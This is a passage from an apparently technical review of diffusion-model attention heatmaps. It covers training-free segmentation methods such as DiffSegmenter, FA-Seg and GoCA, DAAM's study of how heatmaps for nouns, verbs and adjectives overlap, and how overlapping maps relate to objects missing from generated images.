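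Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each part on the PASCAL VOC training photographs, with the correct class names supplied. An equal average of the four grid sizes scored 61.3. Spreading the scores with self-attention from all layers raised this to 65.0, and using only the finest self-attention maps, at 64×64, raised it to 67.9. Using the hand-set weights as well raised it to 70.5. The prompt's wording mattered about as much as self-attention, since the full method scored only 65.3 without the descriptive words and the extra weight on the name.

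Self-attention made a much bigger difference in *FA-Seg*. Without it, the mIoU fell from 64.0 to 39.6 on PASCAL VOC and from 36.2 to 21.3 on COCO-Object, a set of photographs with 80 kinds of object. One possible reason is that *FA-Seg* had to use a predicted list of classes in this test, and the list may have contained wrong names. It also gets its cross-attention scores from a single step.

The main advantage of *FA-Seg* is speed. DiffSegmenter runs the U-Net separately for each candidate class, which takes 0.44 seconds per class on one graphics card. *FA-Seg* computes the maps for all the candidates together in 0.36 seconds. It also weights the cross-attention grids more unevenly, giving 0.7 to the 16×16 grid, 0.15 each to the 8×8 and 32×32 grids, and zero to the finest grid.

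SeeDiff, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2025 to make training data, uses cross-attention only to find a starting point. It takes the positions that score at least 0.5 in the 16×16 cross-attention map as seeds and averages their self-attention maps to get a larger region. It then picks new seeds from that region and repeats the process on a finer grid. Finally, it grows a second region from the background in the same way and uses it to trim the object's mask.

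Park and colleagues compared the stages by training Mask2Former on the masks from each one and testing it on PASCAL VOC. Masks from cross-attention alone led to an mIoU of 68.8. Repeated growth raised it to 73.2, and the background step raised it to 79.6. The background step works so well partly because SeeDiff is applied to images generated from simple prompts, which tend to have uniform backgrounds. It would probably help less on photographs of cluttered rooms.

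### Regions without names

Since self-attention is so good at grouping pixels, it might seem that a segmenter could do without cross-attention. Tian, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Diffuse, Attend, and Segment*, built one called DiffSeg. It runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 once on the photograph with an empty text and combines the self-attention maps from all 16 layers. The result is one map for each of the 4,096 positions, with scores that sum to 1. Positions on the same object tend to have similar maps, so DiffSeg merges maps that resemble each other. It measures the difference between two maps P and Q as

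D(P, Q) = ½ · [ Σ p log(p/q) + Σ q log(q/p) ]

where p and q are the two maps' scores at the same position. For maps with only two cells, [0.9, 0.1] and [0.5, 0.5] differ by 0.44, while [0.95, 0.05] and [0.05, 0.95] differ by 2.65. With the threshold of 1.1 that Tian and colleagues used for COCO photographs, DiffSeg would merge the first pair but not the second.

DiffSeg starts from 256 evenly spaced positions and averages each one's map with all the maps that are similar enough. It then merges the resulting maps with one another in two more rounds and assigns each pixel to the region whose map has the highest value there. Unlike with many clustering methods, users don't have to specify the number of regions in advance.

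The regions have no names, because self-attention compares image positions only with one another and the text prompt is empty. To score the regions, Tian and colleagues matched them with the hand-drawn masks in whichever way gave the best overall agreement. With this matching, DiffSeg scored 43.6 on COCO-Stuff-27, which has 27 broad classes, and 21.2 on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. These scores are not comparable with DiffSegmenter's, because the hand-drawn masks were used to name the regions.

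Later work shows how much naming the regions affects the score. *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies* (Nakhli, Ramachandran and Ballan, 2026) combines self-attention with other U-Net features and chooses a suitable timestep for each pixel. With regions matched to the hand-drawn masks, its method scored 58.2 on PASCAL VOC and 55.4 on Pascal Context, which has 59 classes, including background materials. DiffSeg scored 47.6 on both. Having to choose the right word for each region lowered the newer method's scores to 44.0 and 22.4, a loss of more than half on Pascal Context.

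### Why better generators did not always give better masks

If these methods work because of what a generator has learned about objects, better generators should produce better masks. In March 2026, Meng and colleagues tested this with four models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-Sigma and Flux. The last two are diffusion transformers, newer generators that use transformer layers instead of a U-Net. They first took a plain average of the cross-attention maps from all layers.

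The newer models did only somewhat better. With plain averaging, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 44.3 on PASCAL VOC, PixArt-Sigma scored 45.2, and Stable Diffusion XL scored 51.1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also reached 51.1 when Meng and colleagues averaged only eight layers chosen by hand. Choosing layers by hand is less practical for the newer models, which have more complicated structures.

Meng and colleagues identify two causes. The attention heads and layers do not contribute equally to the image, so a plain average gives some of them too much weight. Special tokens also take up a different share of the attention at each pixel, which distorts the scores left for the words. Their solution, GoCA (Generative scaling of Cross-Attention), calculates the weights automatically and removes the special tokens from the scores.

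#### Weights based on contribution

An attention head's scores show how it mixes the tokens' values, but not how much the result changes the image. GoCA therefore looks at what each head adds to the layer's output. At any pixel, the output o is a sum of one vector from each head:

o = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_h, with c_n = A_n V_n W_n

Here A_n holds head n's attention scores at that pixel, V_n holds the values, and W_n is the head's part of the layer's final learned step. The weight of head n is

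w_n = (c_n · o) / (c_1 · o + … + c_h · o)

The dot product c_n · o is large when the head's vector is long and points in the same direction as the output. Suppose a layer has two heads, whose vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 0). The output is their sum, (4, 1), and the dot products are 13 and 4. The first head's weight is 13/17, or 0.76, and the second's is 0.24. DAAM would give both heads the same weight.

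GoCA calculates these weights separately for every pixel, so a head can have a large weight on the cat and a very small one on the grass. A head whose vector points against the output would get a negative weight.

These weights account for the values, which an attention map leaves out. But each weight applies to a whole head, not to a particular word. A head could get a large weight at a pixel because of the start token's contribution, and GoCA would then also give a large weight to that head's scores for "cat". The weights are useful for combining maps, but they do not measure how much "cat" influenced the pixel.

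The layers need a different approach, because each one works on the output of those before it, and their contributions don't simply add up. Meng and colleagues compare each layer with a reference map of which positions belong together. They take the features F from one layer, chosen because an earlier study had found its features to be of high quality, and compute

R = softmax(FFᵀ/√d)

This has the same form as a self-attention table. The weight of layer m is the similarity between R and the layer's own self-attention table S_m, divided by the total for all the layers:

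u_m = (R · S_m) / (R · S_1 + R · S_2 + …)

The dot here means multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. The final map is a sum over layers and heads:

A = Σ_m u_m Σ_n w_mn A_mn

where w_mn is the weight of head n in layer m.

This assumes that a layer with useful self-attention also has useful cross-attention. Meng and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and don't test it directly. Their results are consistent with it, since the automatic layer weights did slightly better than the hand-picked layers with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The choice of reference layer made little difference, with four options scoring between 39.4 and 40.4 on Pascal Context.

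#### Removing the special tokens

Even with good weights, the scores for different words are hard to compare, because words for foreground objects tend to get much higher scores than words for the background. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the lowest score for "cat" is almost as high as the highest score for "grass". If each pixel were assigned to the word with the highest score, the whole image could be labeled "cat".

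Earlier methods, including DiffSegmenter, handle this by rescaling each word's scores to run from 0 to 1. This makes scores comparable between words, but it requires each word's scores to be comparable between pixels. They often aren't, because a special token that takes a large share of a pixel's attention leaves less for every word.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the start token's share tends to be larger in the background than on the main object. This lowers the score for "grass" exactly where the grass is. Suppose the text is "cat grass" and the photograph has two pixels, one on the cat's face and one on the lawn:

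| Pixel | Start token | "cat" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Lawn | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The score for "grass" is higher on the cat's face than on the lawn, although on the lawn "grass" scores three times as high as "cat". Stretching each word's scores to run from 0 to 1 makes things worse by removing this difference. Both words then score 1 on the face and 0 on the lawn, so the heatmap for "grass" is bright on the face and dark on the lawn.

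GoCA first divides each word's score by the total for the words that name objects or materials:

A′(i, k) = A(i, k) / Σ_j A(i, j)

Here i is the pixel, k is the word, and the sum covers only these content words. It leaves out the special tokens and also words such as "a" and "of". On the face, the two words share 0.60, so "cat" gets 0.48/0.60 = 0.80 and "grass" gets 0.20. On the lawn they share 0.12, so "cat" gets 0.25 and "grass" gets 0.75. GoCA then stretches the scores for each word:

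A″(i, k) = (A′(i, k) − min A′(·, k)) / (max A′(·, k) − min A′(·, k))

The minimum and maximum are taken over all pixels. "Cat" now scores 1 on the face and 0 on the lawn, and "grass" scores the reverse, so both pixels get the right class. Finally, GoCA spreads the scores with self-attention, much as DiffSegmenter does.

The same procedure works for the other models, although different tokens get the high attention scores. In PixArt-Sigma and Flux, it is the end token. In Stable Diffusion XL, the start token's score is exactly zero, and words such as "of" score high instead. GoCA therefore leaves out both kinds of token.

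After rescaling, a word's score shows only how it compares with the other words on the list, not what share of the attention it received. Adding "wall" would therefore change the heatmap for "cat". If "cat" were the only content word, its score would be divided by itself, and every pixel would get 1. GoCA therefore can't segment a photograph with only one listed object unless the list also includes something from the background.

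### What GoCA improved

Meng and colleagues compared GoCA with a plain average on five datasets, including ADE20K, which has 150 classes. Each entry gives the mIoU before and after:

| Model | PASCAL VOC | Pascal Context | COCO-Object | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 44.3 → 60.7 | 32.3 → 40.4 | 32.3 → 39.2 | 11.8 → 16.1 | 18.0 → 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 51.1 → 65.6 | 35.7 → 42.3 | 37.2 → 44.3 | 16.1 → 21.2 | 18.6 → 23.2 |
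| PixArt-Sigma | 45.2 → 63.6 | 37.0 → 43.2 | 33.4 → 39.8 | 22.5 → 22.6 | 19.1 → 23.8 |
| Flux | 55.7 → 70.7 | 48.4 → 51.1 | 43.3 → 48.1 | 25.6 → 27.1 | 24.5 → 29.3 |

GoCA improves every entry in the table, by 14 to 18 points on PASCAL VOC and usually by 3 to 8 points on the harder datasets. The gains are less impressive on Cityscapes, where PixArt-Sigma barely improves and Stable Diffusion 1.5 reaches only 16.1, below the 18.4 it scored with hand-picked layers.

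Meng and colleagues conclude that GoCA lets segmentation benefit from stronger generators, but it is better described as an improvement for all the models, old and new. The three newer models beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on every dataset when they all use GoCA, but they also did so with a plain average, sometimes by a small margin. GoCA reduced Flux's lead over Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 11.4 points to 10.0 on PASCAL VOC, and the lead also shrank on three of the other four datasets. Its main benefit for the newer models is that nobody has to choose their layers by hand.

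Testing the parts separately on PASCAL VOC gave very different results for two of the models:

| Version | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 44.3 | 51.1 |
| Only head weights | 44.8 | 56.1 |
| Only layer weights | 52.1 | 51.3 |
| Only rescaling | 52.6 | 51.4 |
| All three | 60.7 | 65.6 |

With version 1.5, the separate gains add up to 16.6 points, almost the same as the 16.4 points for all three parts together. With XL, they add up to only 5.5 points but the full method gains 14.5, so the parts must depend on one another. For example, rescaling may help only once the weights have removed the worst maps. Meng and colleagues didn't test the parts in pairs, so it isn't clear which combination matters.

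Better segmentation can also improve the images a model generates. The S-CFG technique segments the picture during generation and adjusts the strength of classifier-free guidance for each region. Meng and colleagues used GoCA for the segmentation and measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). The distance, averaged over three random seeds, was 20.1 with ordinary guidance, 19.4 with S-CFG and 19.1 with S-CFG and GoCA together. The improvement from GoCA was small, but it appeared with each seed.

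### Who supplies the class names

Papers often call these segmenters zero-shot. Tian and colleagues use the term for a model that was never trained for segmentation, just as CLIP can classify photographs without having been trained as a classifier. Stable Diffusion meets this definition, but DiffSegmenter, FA-Seg and GoCA all start with a list of the objects that are probably in the photograph, so the diffusion model mostly has to locate them.

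They need the list because they stretch each word's scores to run from 0 to 1. If the photograph shows a cat on a sofa and the list also contains "sheep", the scores for "sheep" might run only from 0.001 to 0.003, but stretching raises the highest to 1. That score is likely to be somewhere on the cat, so part of the cat could be labelled "sheep". *FA-Seg* includes examples in which names of absent objects produce bright, misleading maps. Meng and colleagues consider the dependence on the list a drawback and hope that future work will remove it.

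*FA-Seg* also measures how much the list matters. This table compares class names from different sources, using the same segmentation method throughout. TagCLIP is a version of CLIP adapted to find several objects in one picture.

| Dataset | BLIP | CLIP | TagCLIP | TagCLIP and BLIP | True classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 58.3 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Pascal Context | 26.4 | 23.9 | 29.3 | 31.3 | 45.1 |
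| COCO-Object | 34.3 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 36.2 | 38.8 |

On PASCAL VOC, the true class list scores 11.4 points higher than the worst list. *FA-Seg* beats DiffSegmenter by only 3.9 points there, and replacing BLIP with CLIP changes the score by more than that. On Pascal Context, the true list scores almost 14 points higher than the best predicted one. Unless the methods being compared used the same list, a higher score may therefore mean only that one method used a better list.

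GoCA gets its list from GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI that can also interpret images. GPT-4o names the objects in each photograph, including background objects that are not among the dataset's classes. If a background name such as "wall" scores higher than "cat" at a pixel, the pixel counts as background, which tightens the cat's outline.

Comparing the scores before and after GoCA is fair, because Meng and colleagues used GPT-4o's lists for both. Comparing GoCA's 60.7 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DiffSegmenter's 60.1 is less fair. When Meng and colleagues tried GPT-4o's lists with DiffSegmenter, its score fell from 60.4 to 47.1 at best. They reasonably argue that GPT-4o's help can't explain all of GoCA's improvement. But the result also shows that a list can suit one method and harm another, so we can't infer from it how GoCA would do without GPT-4o.

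The treatment of the background can change the scores just as much. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran DiffSegmenter in 2026, it scored 33.4 on PASCAL VOC and 24.8 on COCO-Object, below the published 60.1 and 37.9, but 40.5 on Pascal Context, above the published 27.5. Chakraborty's group counted the background as a class on the first two datasets but not on Pascal Context, where Wang and colleagues had included it. This pattern suggests that the two groups handled the background differently, although other differences may have contributed to the gaps.

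### Comparison with trained segmenters

Flux with GoCA still performs well below models trained on hand-drawn masks. In Park and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, GoCA's best score was 70.7, while Mask2Former trained on real photographs scored 77.3 or 84.3, depending on its backbone. The real gap is probably larger, because Mask2Former must also identify which of the 20 classes are present.

The gap is much larger on street scenes. Flux with GoCA scores 27.1 on Cityscapes, while Mask2Former with Swin-B, trained on about 3,000 photographs, reaches 85.5 for people and 96.0 for vehicles. People and vehicles are probably easier to segment than some of the other classes, such as poles and traffic signs, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

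One reason is the coarse grid. A Cityscapes photograph is 2,048×1,024 pixels, so each cell of a 64×64 grid covers 32×16 pixels. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that thin objects can be narrower than a single cell. When Tian and colleagues enlarged DiffSeg's input from 320×320 to 512×512 pixels, its score rose from 15.2 to 21.2 on Cityscapes, but only from 43.0 to 43.6 on COCO-Stuff-27.

A trained model is usually better when hand-drawn masks are available for the right classes. Heatmap methods are more useful for classes that no dataset covers, since the user only has to type a name. But trained models are becoming more flexible. *Diffusion Model as a Generalist Segmentation Learner* (2026) fine-tunes a pretrained text-to-image model on photographs paired with correct segmentation maps. It reports that the model achieves state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks, handles new class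 names, and works on medical, satellite and agricultural images.

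## How nouns, adjectives and verbs spread across an image

Most tests of word heatmaps use only nouns, because an annotator can draw a mask for "bus" but not for "running" or "quickly". In 2023, Tang and colleagues asked people to rate heatmaps for many parts of speech, and measured how the masks of grammatically related words overlap. The raters found most heatmaps for verbs and adjectives plausible. Verbs and adjectives also tended to have larger masks than the nouns they go with, so the mask for "red" may extend well beyond the red bus. The larger masks could just mean that these words have flatter heatmaps. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on a newer model.

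### Human ratings

Tang and colleagues took 200 words from each of the 14 most common parts of speech in COCO captions, which gave 2,800 word-prompt pairs. For each pair, they generated an image with a new random seed and made a heatmap for the word.

Three people judged each heatmap through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw the image, the heatmap and the prompt with the word in red, and rated how well the highlighting reflected the word on a scale of bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. They could also answer that the image was too poor or the word too abstract. The heatmap's score is the median of its three ratings, so ratings of fair, good and excellent give a score of good.

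Fifty people took part, and none supplied more than 18% of the ratings. Tang and colleagues included some punctuation marks to catch careless raters, and removed anyone who rated a punctuation mark instead of choosing one of the two opt-out answers. They rejected fewer than 2% of the tasks.

Tang and colleagues dropped a heatmap if any of the three raters called its word too abstract. This removed so many articles, prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks that only six parts of speech had enough ratings left. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged close to 4 (good) or slightly above it, while numerals and adverbs were nearer to fair. More than 80% of the heatmaps for numerals and adverbs scored fair or better, as did more than 90% for the other four.

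The examples suggest that numerals and adverbs did worse because it's harder to judge whether their heatmaps cover the right places. The heatmap for "blue" covers the blue part of a teapot, and one for a verb covers a runner's fists and legs. But one for a numeral is bright at the edges of some giraffes, and one for an adverb is bright at a runner's feet and the blurred ground.

Dropping words that raters call too abstract makes sense for "the", but the raters made that choice after seeing the heatmap. A rater who saw a meaningless heatmap for "together" might call the word too abstract instead of calling the heatmap bad. That would remove a failure from the results and make the averages too high.

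Seeing the heatmap first also makes it easier to approve. A rater who sees the legs highlighted for "running" can easily find a reason for it, and might also have accepted a heatmap that covered the whole runner, or the runner and the track. Tang and colleagues concede that several heatmaps could suit the same word, and that the one for "quickly" might suit "running" equally well. They aimed only to show that the heatmaps are plausible and not meaningless blotches, and the ratings support that.

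The ratings don't show that the heatmap for "running" is related to the action. A heatmap that covered the whole man would probably get a good rating for "man", for "running" and for any adjective that describes him. Researchers could test this by swapping some of the heatmaps within a prompt, so that raters sometimes saw the one for "man" under the label "running". If the swapped heatmaps scored just as well, a good rating for a verb would show only that the heatmap covered the right person.

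The closest thing to such a control is a brief comparison with CLIPSeg, the trained model that beat DAAM at outlining nouns. CLIPSeg's maps averaged 2.5 and DAAM's 3.4, so the raters did not approve of everything. DAAM was significantly better on verbs, proper nouns and adverbs, but not on nouns and adjectives. CLIPSeg was easy to beat on verbs and adverbs because it produced no usable maps for them. DAAM's 3.4 equals the lowest average for any of the six parts of speech in the main study, so an average over all six should be higher. The comparison probably used a different set of words.

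### Three measures of overlap

For the grammar study, which needed no raters, Tang and colleagues generated images from 1,000 COCO captions and made a heatmap for every word. They then used a parser, a program that identifies grammatical relations, to pair each governing word with its dependents. In "a boy kicks a red ball", "kicks" governs both its subject, "boy", and its object, "ball", while "ball" governs "red". The ten most common relations gave 8,000 word pairs.

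Tang and colleagues turned the heatmaps into masks and compared the two masks in each pair. Besides the IoU, they measured how much of each mask lies inside the other. If D is the dependent's mask, G is the governing word's mask, D ∩ G is the area they share, and |D| is the number of pixels in D, these two measures are

share of the dependent's mask inside the other = |D ∩ G| / |D|

share of the governing word's mask inside the other = |D ∩ G| / |G|

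For example, suppose an image is a single row of ten cells. The mask for "kicks" covers cells 1 to 8, and the mask for "ball" covers cells 6 to 9. They share three cells and together cover nine, so the IoU is 3/9, or 0.33. Three of the four cells for "ball" (75%) lie inside the mask for "kicks", but three of the eight cells for "kicks" (38%) lie inside the mask for "ball". The IoU is the same whichever word comes first, while the two percentages show which mask contains more of the other.

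These are the averages in percent, with the governing word first in each pair:

| Pair | Dependent's mask inside the other | Governing word's mask inside the other | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 65.1 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| All related words | 62.3 | 62.0 | 43.4 |
| Verb and object ("kicks", "ball") | 75.6 | 46.3 | 55.4 (probably a misprint) |
| Verb and subject ("kicks", "boy") | 76.4 | 63.9 | 52.2 |
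| Noun and following verb ("man", "riding") | 67.4 | 79.3 | 55.4 |
| Noun and adjective ("ball", "red") | 62.4 | 77.6 | 51.1 |
| Nouns joined by "of" ("pile", "oranges") | 73.5 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
| Compound nouns ("cream", "ice") | 71.3 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
| Nouns joined by "and" ("cat", "dog") | 58.0 | 56.1 | 38.2 |
| Noun and article | 54.8 | 52.2 | 35.0 |
| Noun and preposition | 51.7 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
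| Word and punctuation mark | 68.2 | 70.0 | 49.5 |
| Words for the same thing ("man", "his") | 84.8 | 77.4 | 66.6 |

The mIoU for verbs and objects can't be right. The combined area of two masks is at least as large as either mask alone, so the IoU can't be larger than either of the two shares, yet 55.4 is larger than 46.3. For a single pair with shares a and b,

IoU = 1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1)

This holds only roughly for averages, but it comes within 5 points of the published mIoU in every row except the one for verbs and objects, where it gives about 40 and the published figure is 55.4. That figure may be a copying error, since it also appears in the row for a noun and a following verb. The two shares for verbs and objects are probably correct, because Tang and colleagues also give the 29-point gap between them in their text.

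### Unrelated words overlap too

The heatmaps of verbs and their subjects overlap with an mIoU of 52.2, but this is weak evidence that the model connects them, because unrelated words score 47.5. Adjectives and their nouns score only 3.6 points above that baseline. On average, related words overlap slightly less than unrelated ones, partly because articles and prepositions overlap so little with their nouns.

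The masks of unrelated words overlap much more than they would by chance. In the October 2022 version of the DAAM paper, the masks for most parts of speech covered about 30% of the image. If masks of that size were placed at random, about 30% of one would lie inside another, but for unrelated words the figure is about 65%.

The start token may explain part of this. It tends to leave more attention for the words on the main object than in the background, so even unrelated words can all have brighter heatmaps on the object. Many captions also describe one main subject and its surroundings, so different words often do concern the same area.

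Words that refer to the same thing are the one clear exception, at 19 points above the baseline. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model identifies such words. The text encoder may do this before the U-Net runs. In "a man and his dog", the encoder's vector for "his" can already contain information about the man.

### Larger masks for verbs and adjectives

The share of one word's mask that lies inside the other's can differ from the reverse share, and this gap varies much more between relations than the overlap does. The gap is 1 point for unrelated words, 12 points for verbs and their subjects, and 30 points for verbs and their objects. About 76% of the object's mask lies inside the verb's, but 46% of the verb's lies inside the object's. Adjectives depend grammatically on their nouns, as objects do on their verbs, but their gap runs in the opposite direction, with 78% of the noun's mask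 inside the adjective's and 62% of the adjective's inside the noun's. Tang and colleagues found that all the gaps above 10 points were statistically significant, so they probably don't come from the choice of captions.

*What the DAAM* suggests that verbs provide context for the subject, the object and their surroundings. In "a boy kicks a ball", this would mean that the mask for "kicks" covers the boy, the ball and some of the space between them. The paper considers the large mask for a word such as "pile" reasonable because the word names the whole collection. The expectation was that an object's mask would contain the masks of its adjectives. The paper attributes the opposite result to entanglement, in which the model mixes an object's features with those of the scene. Part of the evidence is that swapping adjectives in a prompt changed the background along with the object.

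These are conjectures, and the measurements also allow a simpler explanation. Dividing one share by the other gives

(|D ∩ G| / |D|) / (|D ∩ G| / |G|) = |G| / |D|

The shared area cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the sizes of the two masks. In the example, 75% is twice 37.5% because the mask for "kicks" has eight cells and the mask for "ball" has four. The gaps in the table therefore mean that verbs' masks are roughly 60% larger than their objects' and 20% larger than their subjects', and that adjectives' masks are about 25% larger than their nouns'. These figures are rough because they come from averages.

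A larger mask doesn't necessarily mean more influence, since a weak, flat heatmap also gives a large mask. Tang and colleagues don't report how much attention each part of speech received, so readers can't tell from the table whether a large mask comes from a flat heatmap or from one that is strong over a wide area.

The pattern seems to depend more on the part of speech than on which word governs the other. The verb governs the noun "boy" in "a boy kicks a ball", while the noun "man" governs the verb "riding" in "a man riding a wave". In both cases, the verb's mask covers more of the noun's mask (76% and 79%) than the noun's mask covers of the verb's (64% and 67%), and the verb's mask is about 20% larger than the mask of the noun performing the action.

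Unrelated words are also a weak baseline for these gaps. Neither word governs the other, so their order in the pair is arbitrary, and any size differences should mostly cancel out in the average. A better baseline would pair an adjective with a noun it doesn't modify. In "a red bus beside a wooden bench", the mask for "red" might contain 78% of the bus. If it also contained 78% of the bench, the mask's large size would explain the overlap, rather than the adjective's relation to "bus".

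Word order might also explain why adjectives spread beyond their nouns. English adjectives usually come before the noun, and Stable Diffusion's text encoder computes each word's vector from only that word and the words before it. The vector for "red" is the same in "a red ball" and "a red bus", so the key computed from it contains no information about which object should be red and could match anything likely to be red. The vector for "ball" can include the redness because "ball" comes after "red". If this is the reason, adjectives may spread less in newer generators whose text encoders use the whole sentence for every word.

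### Later work on adjectives

The few later observations about adjectives neither confirm nor contradict the finding that adjectives extend beyond their nouns. In 2026, Xiao and Legrady found that adjectives such as "red" often share an area with their object, such as an apple, in heatmaps from Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the apple and the table under it are more clearly separate. But they compared the maps by eye and didn't measure areas.

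An adjective's heatmap can spread to objects that don't take on its colour. In one example from *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), the map for "yellow" slightly highlights some floor tiles, but the tiles show no yellow. The paper concludes that misplaced attention contributes little to the final image. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one picture, especially since the background did change when Tang and colleagues swapped adjectives.

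*Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023) enforces overlap between adjectives and their nouns. It adjusts the latent during generation so that an adjective's map covers its own noun and avoids the others. For "a red crown and a golden strawberry", the maps for the two phrases gradually separate. The need for this correction suggests that the model doesn't always match adjectives to their nouns by itself.

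### Later work on verbs

Still images are a limited test for verbs, because a heatmap for "jumping" can show where someone jumps but not when. *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested both location and timing with 504 real video clips and 150 different motion words. According to the supplement, an AI model wrote a caption and a list of motion words for each clip, including postures such as "standing". The researchers excluded clips with a moving camera, then added noise to the rest and recorded the maps that video generators computed while removing the noise.

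OpenAI's o3-pro model scored each map on five criteria, including whether it showed the right place and the right time:

| Method | Video generator | Place | Time | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | VideoCrafter2 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Summed cross-attention | HunyuanVideo | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Summed cross-attention | CogVideoX-5B | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| IMAP | HunyuanVideo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
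| IMAP | CogVideoX-5B | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

IMAP, Jun and colleagues' own method, builds on their observation that a word's attention map can be blurry while its brightest point is still in the right place. It takes only that point from each frame and marks the positions whose features are similar to those at the point. It also uses only the five attention heads in each selected layer whose features differ most between frames, since those are most likely to follow movement. On CogVideoX-5B, the same procedure with all layers and heads averaged 0.41, so most of the improvement came from selecting layers and heads.

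DAAM's low score is hard to compare with the good ratings for verbs in 2023, because the newer test used videos, a language model judged the results against detailed criteria, and DAAM ran on a different generator from the other methods. Still, DAAM scored only 0.36 for location alone, which is a reason not to rely too much on the 2023 ratings. Jun and colleagues' results also suggest that simply summing attention works badly for verbs in newer models, and that those models contain better information about motion than the sums show.

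*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a verb's own token matters in the video generator Wan2.1. For prompts such as "A person kicks another person", Liu and Zhang set the verb's vectors to zero in every cross-attention layer and used an automatic score to measure how clearly the motion still appeared. The score fell by 1.53 for "push", 1.07 for "bite", 0.72 for "kick", 0.56 for "headbutt" and 0.42 for "slap". It rose by 0.10 for "punch", so the punching was about as clear as before.

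A heatmap for "punches" could miss most of what produces the punch. One possible reason is that Wan2.1's text encoder uses the whole sentence to encode each word, so the vector for "person" may also carry information about punching. Liu and Zhang say other parts of the network may also support the motion.

### Later work on articles, prepositions and other small words

Tang and colleagues suggest that articles attend broadly across the image because they have little meaning, but their numbers don't fit this well. If the mask for "a" covered most of the image, it would contain nearly all of the noun's mask, but it contains only 52%. The two masks are about the same size and often lie in different places. Word order could again explain this, since the vector for "a" contains nothing about the noun that follows.

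*StableSemantics* (2024) describes a similar pattern in a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL. Heatmaps for "a", "the", "his" and "their" usually spread over the background or several objects rather than settling on one. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model stores context in such filler words. That is possible, but a weak heatmap can look much the same. The result for "his" also conflicts with the 2023 study, which used a different model and found high overlap between words for the same thing.

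Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2022) tested Stable Diffusion on seven categories of function words, the small words that hold a sentence together, and found that it handled only a few kinds of pronouns and relative words effectively. Their results, published in *A Visual Tour Of Current Challenges In Multimodal Language Models*, cast doubt on whether the model understood most function words.

Words with little meaning can get a lot of attention. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Not all tokens contribute equally to diffusion learning* that rarer, more meaningful words tend to get low, scattered attention in video generators. They attribute this to the training captions, which contain so many words like "the" and "to" that the model learns those best. The image generator FLUX.2, which wraps each prompt in fixed instructions, is an extreme case. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic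 Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that 92% of the attention from image to text goes to these instructions, and that the most attended token in them is the word "that".

A useful heatmap for a preposition such as "above" might not cover any object. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above blue circle". In one version, which used a random vector for each word, a single attention head mostly controlled where the first shape went. Its map for "above" was brightest at the top of the image and faded towards the bottom, and it appeared at the first timestep, before there were any shapes. Removing this head's response to the relation words reduced the share of images with the correct arrangement from 67% to 33%.

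Someone rating this map for "above" might call it bad or the word too abstract, even though the word had its intended effect on the image. Such a map doesn't always exist, however. When the same researchers used T5, a pretrained text encoder that mixes information between words, the generator took both the relation and the object from a single token. Adding one filler word to the prompt then made its accuracy collapse.

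## Overlapping heatmaps and errors in the image

When a prompt asks for a giraffe and a zebra, Stable Diffusion sometimes draws only one of them. The heatmaps for the two words then tend to overlap, so heavy overlap is a useful warning sign. It is harder to tell whether overlap causes the error, because pushing the maps apart during generation brings back missing objects but also changes much more than the overlap. Swapping a single adjective or gender word can also change parts of the picture in ways the heatmaps don't account for.

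### Pairs of similar objects

In 2023, Tang and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion 2.0 has more trouble drawing two similar things than two different ones. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to sort COCO's objects into groups such as cutlery, fruit and wild animals. They wrote 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". About half paired two objects from the same group, and the rest paired objects from different groups, such as a cake and a bus.

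Three people looked at each image and picked the objects they saw from a list. An image counted as correct if the two objects picked most often were the two in the prompt. Of the images for similar pairs, 52% were correct, compared with 61% for dissimilar pairs. The difference is statistically significant, but the model often failed with dissimilar pairs too.

The heatmaps differed more clearly. At τ = 0.4, the two words' masks had an mIoU of 46.7 for similar pairs and 22.9 for dissimilar ones. Incorrect images also had more overlap than correct ones within each kind of pair. Depending on the kind of pair, 71.7% to 77.5% of the images were correct when the IoU was at most 0.4, but only 9.8% to 36% were correct when it was at least 0.6. Overlap therefore predicts errors much better than the similarity of the objects does.

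Overlap is still an imperfect sign of errors, since more than a fifth of the images with low overlap were wrong. The cutoffs may not suit other prompts, because even unrelated words in ordinary captions overlap with an mIoU of 47.5, about the same as the similar nouns here.

### Symptom or cause

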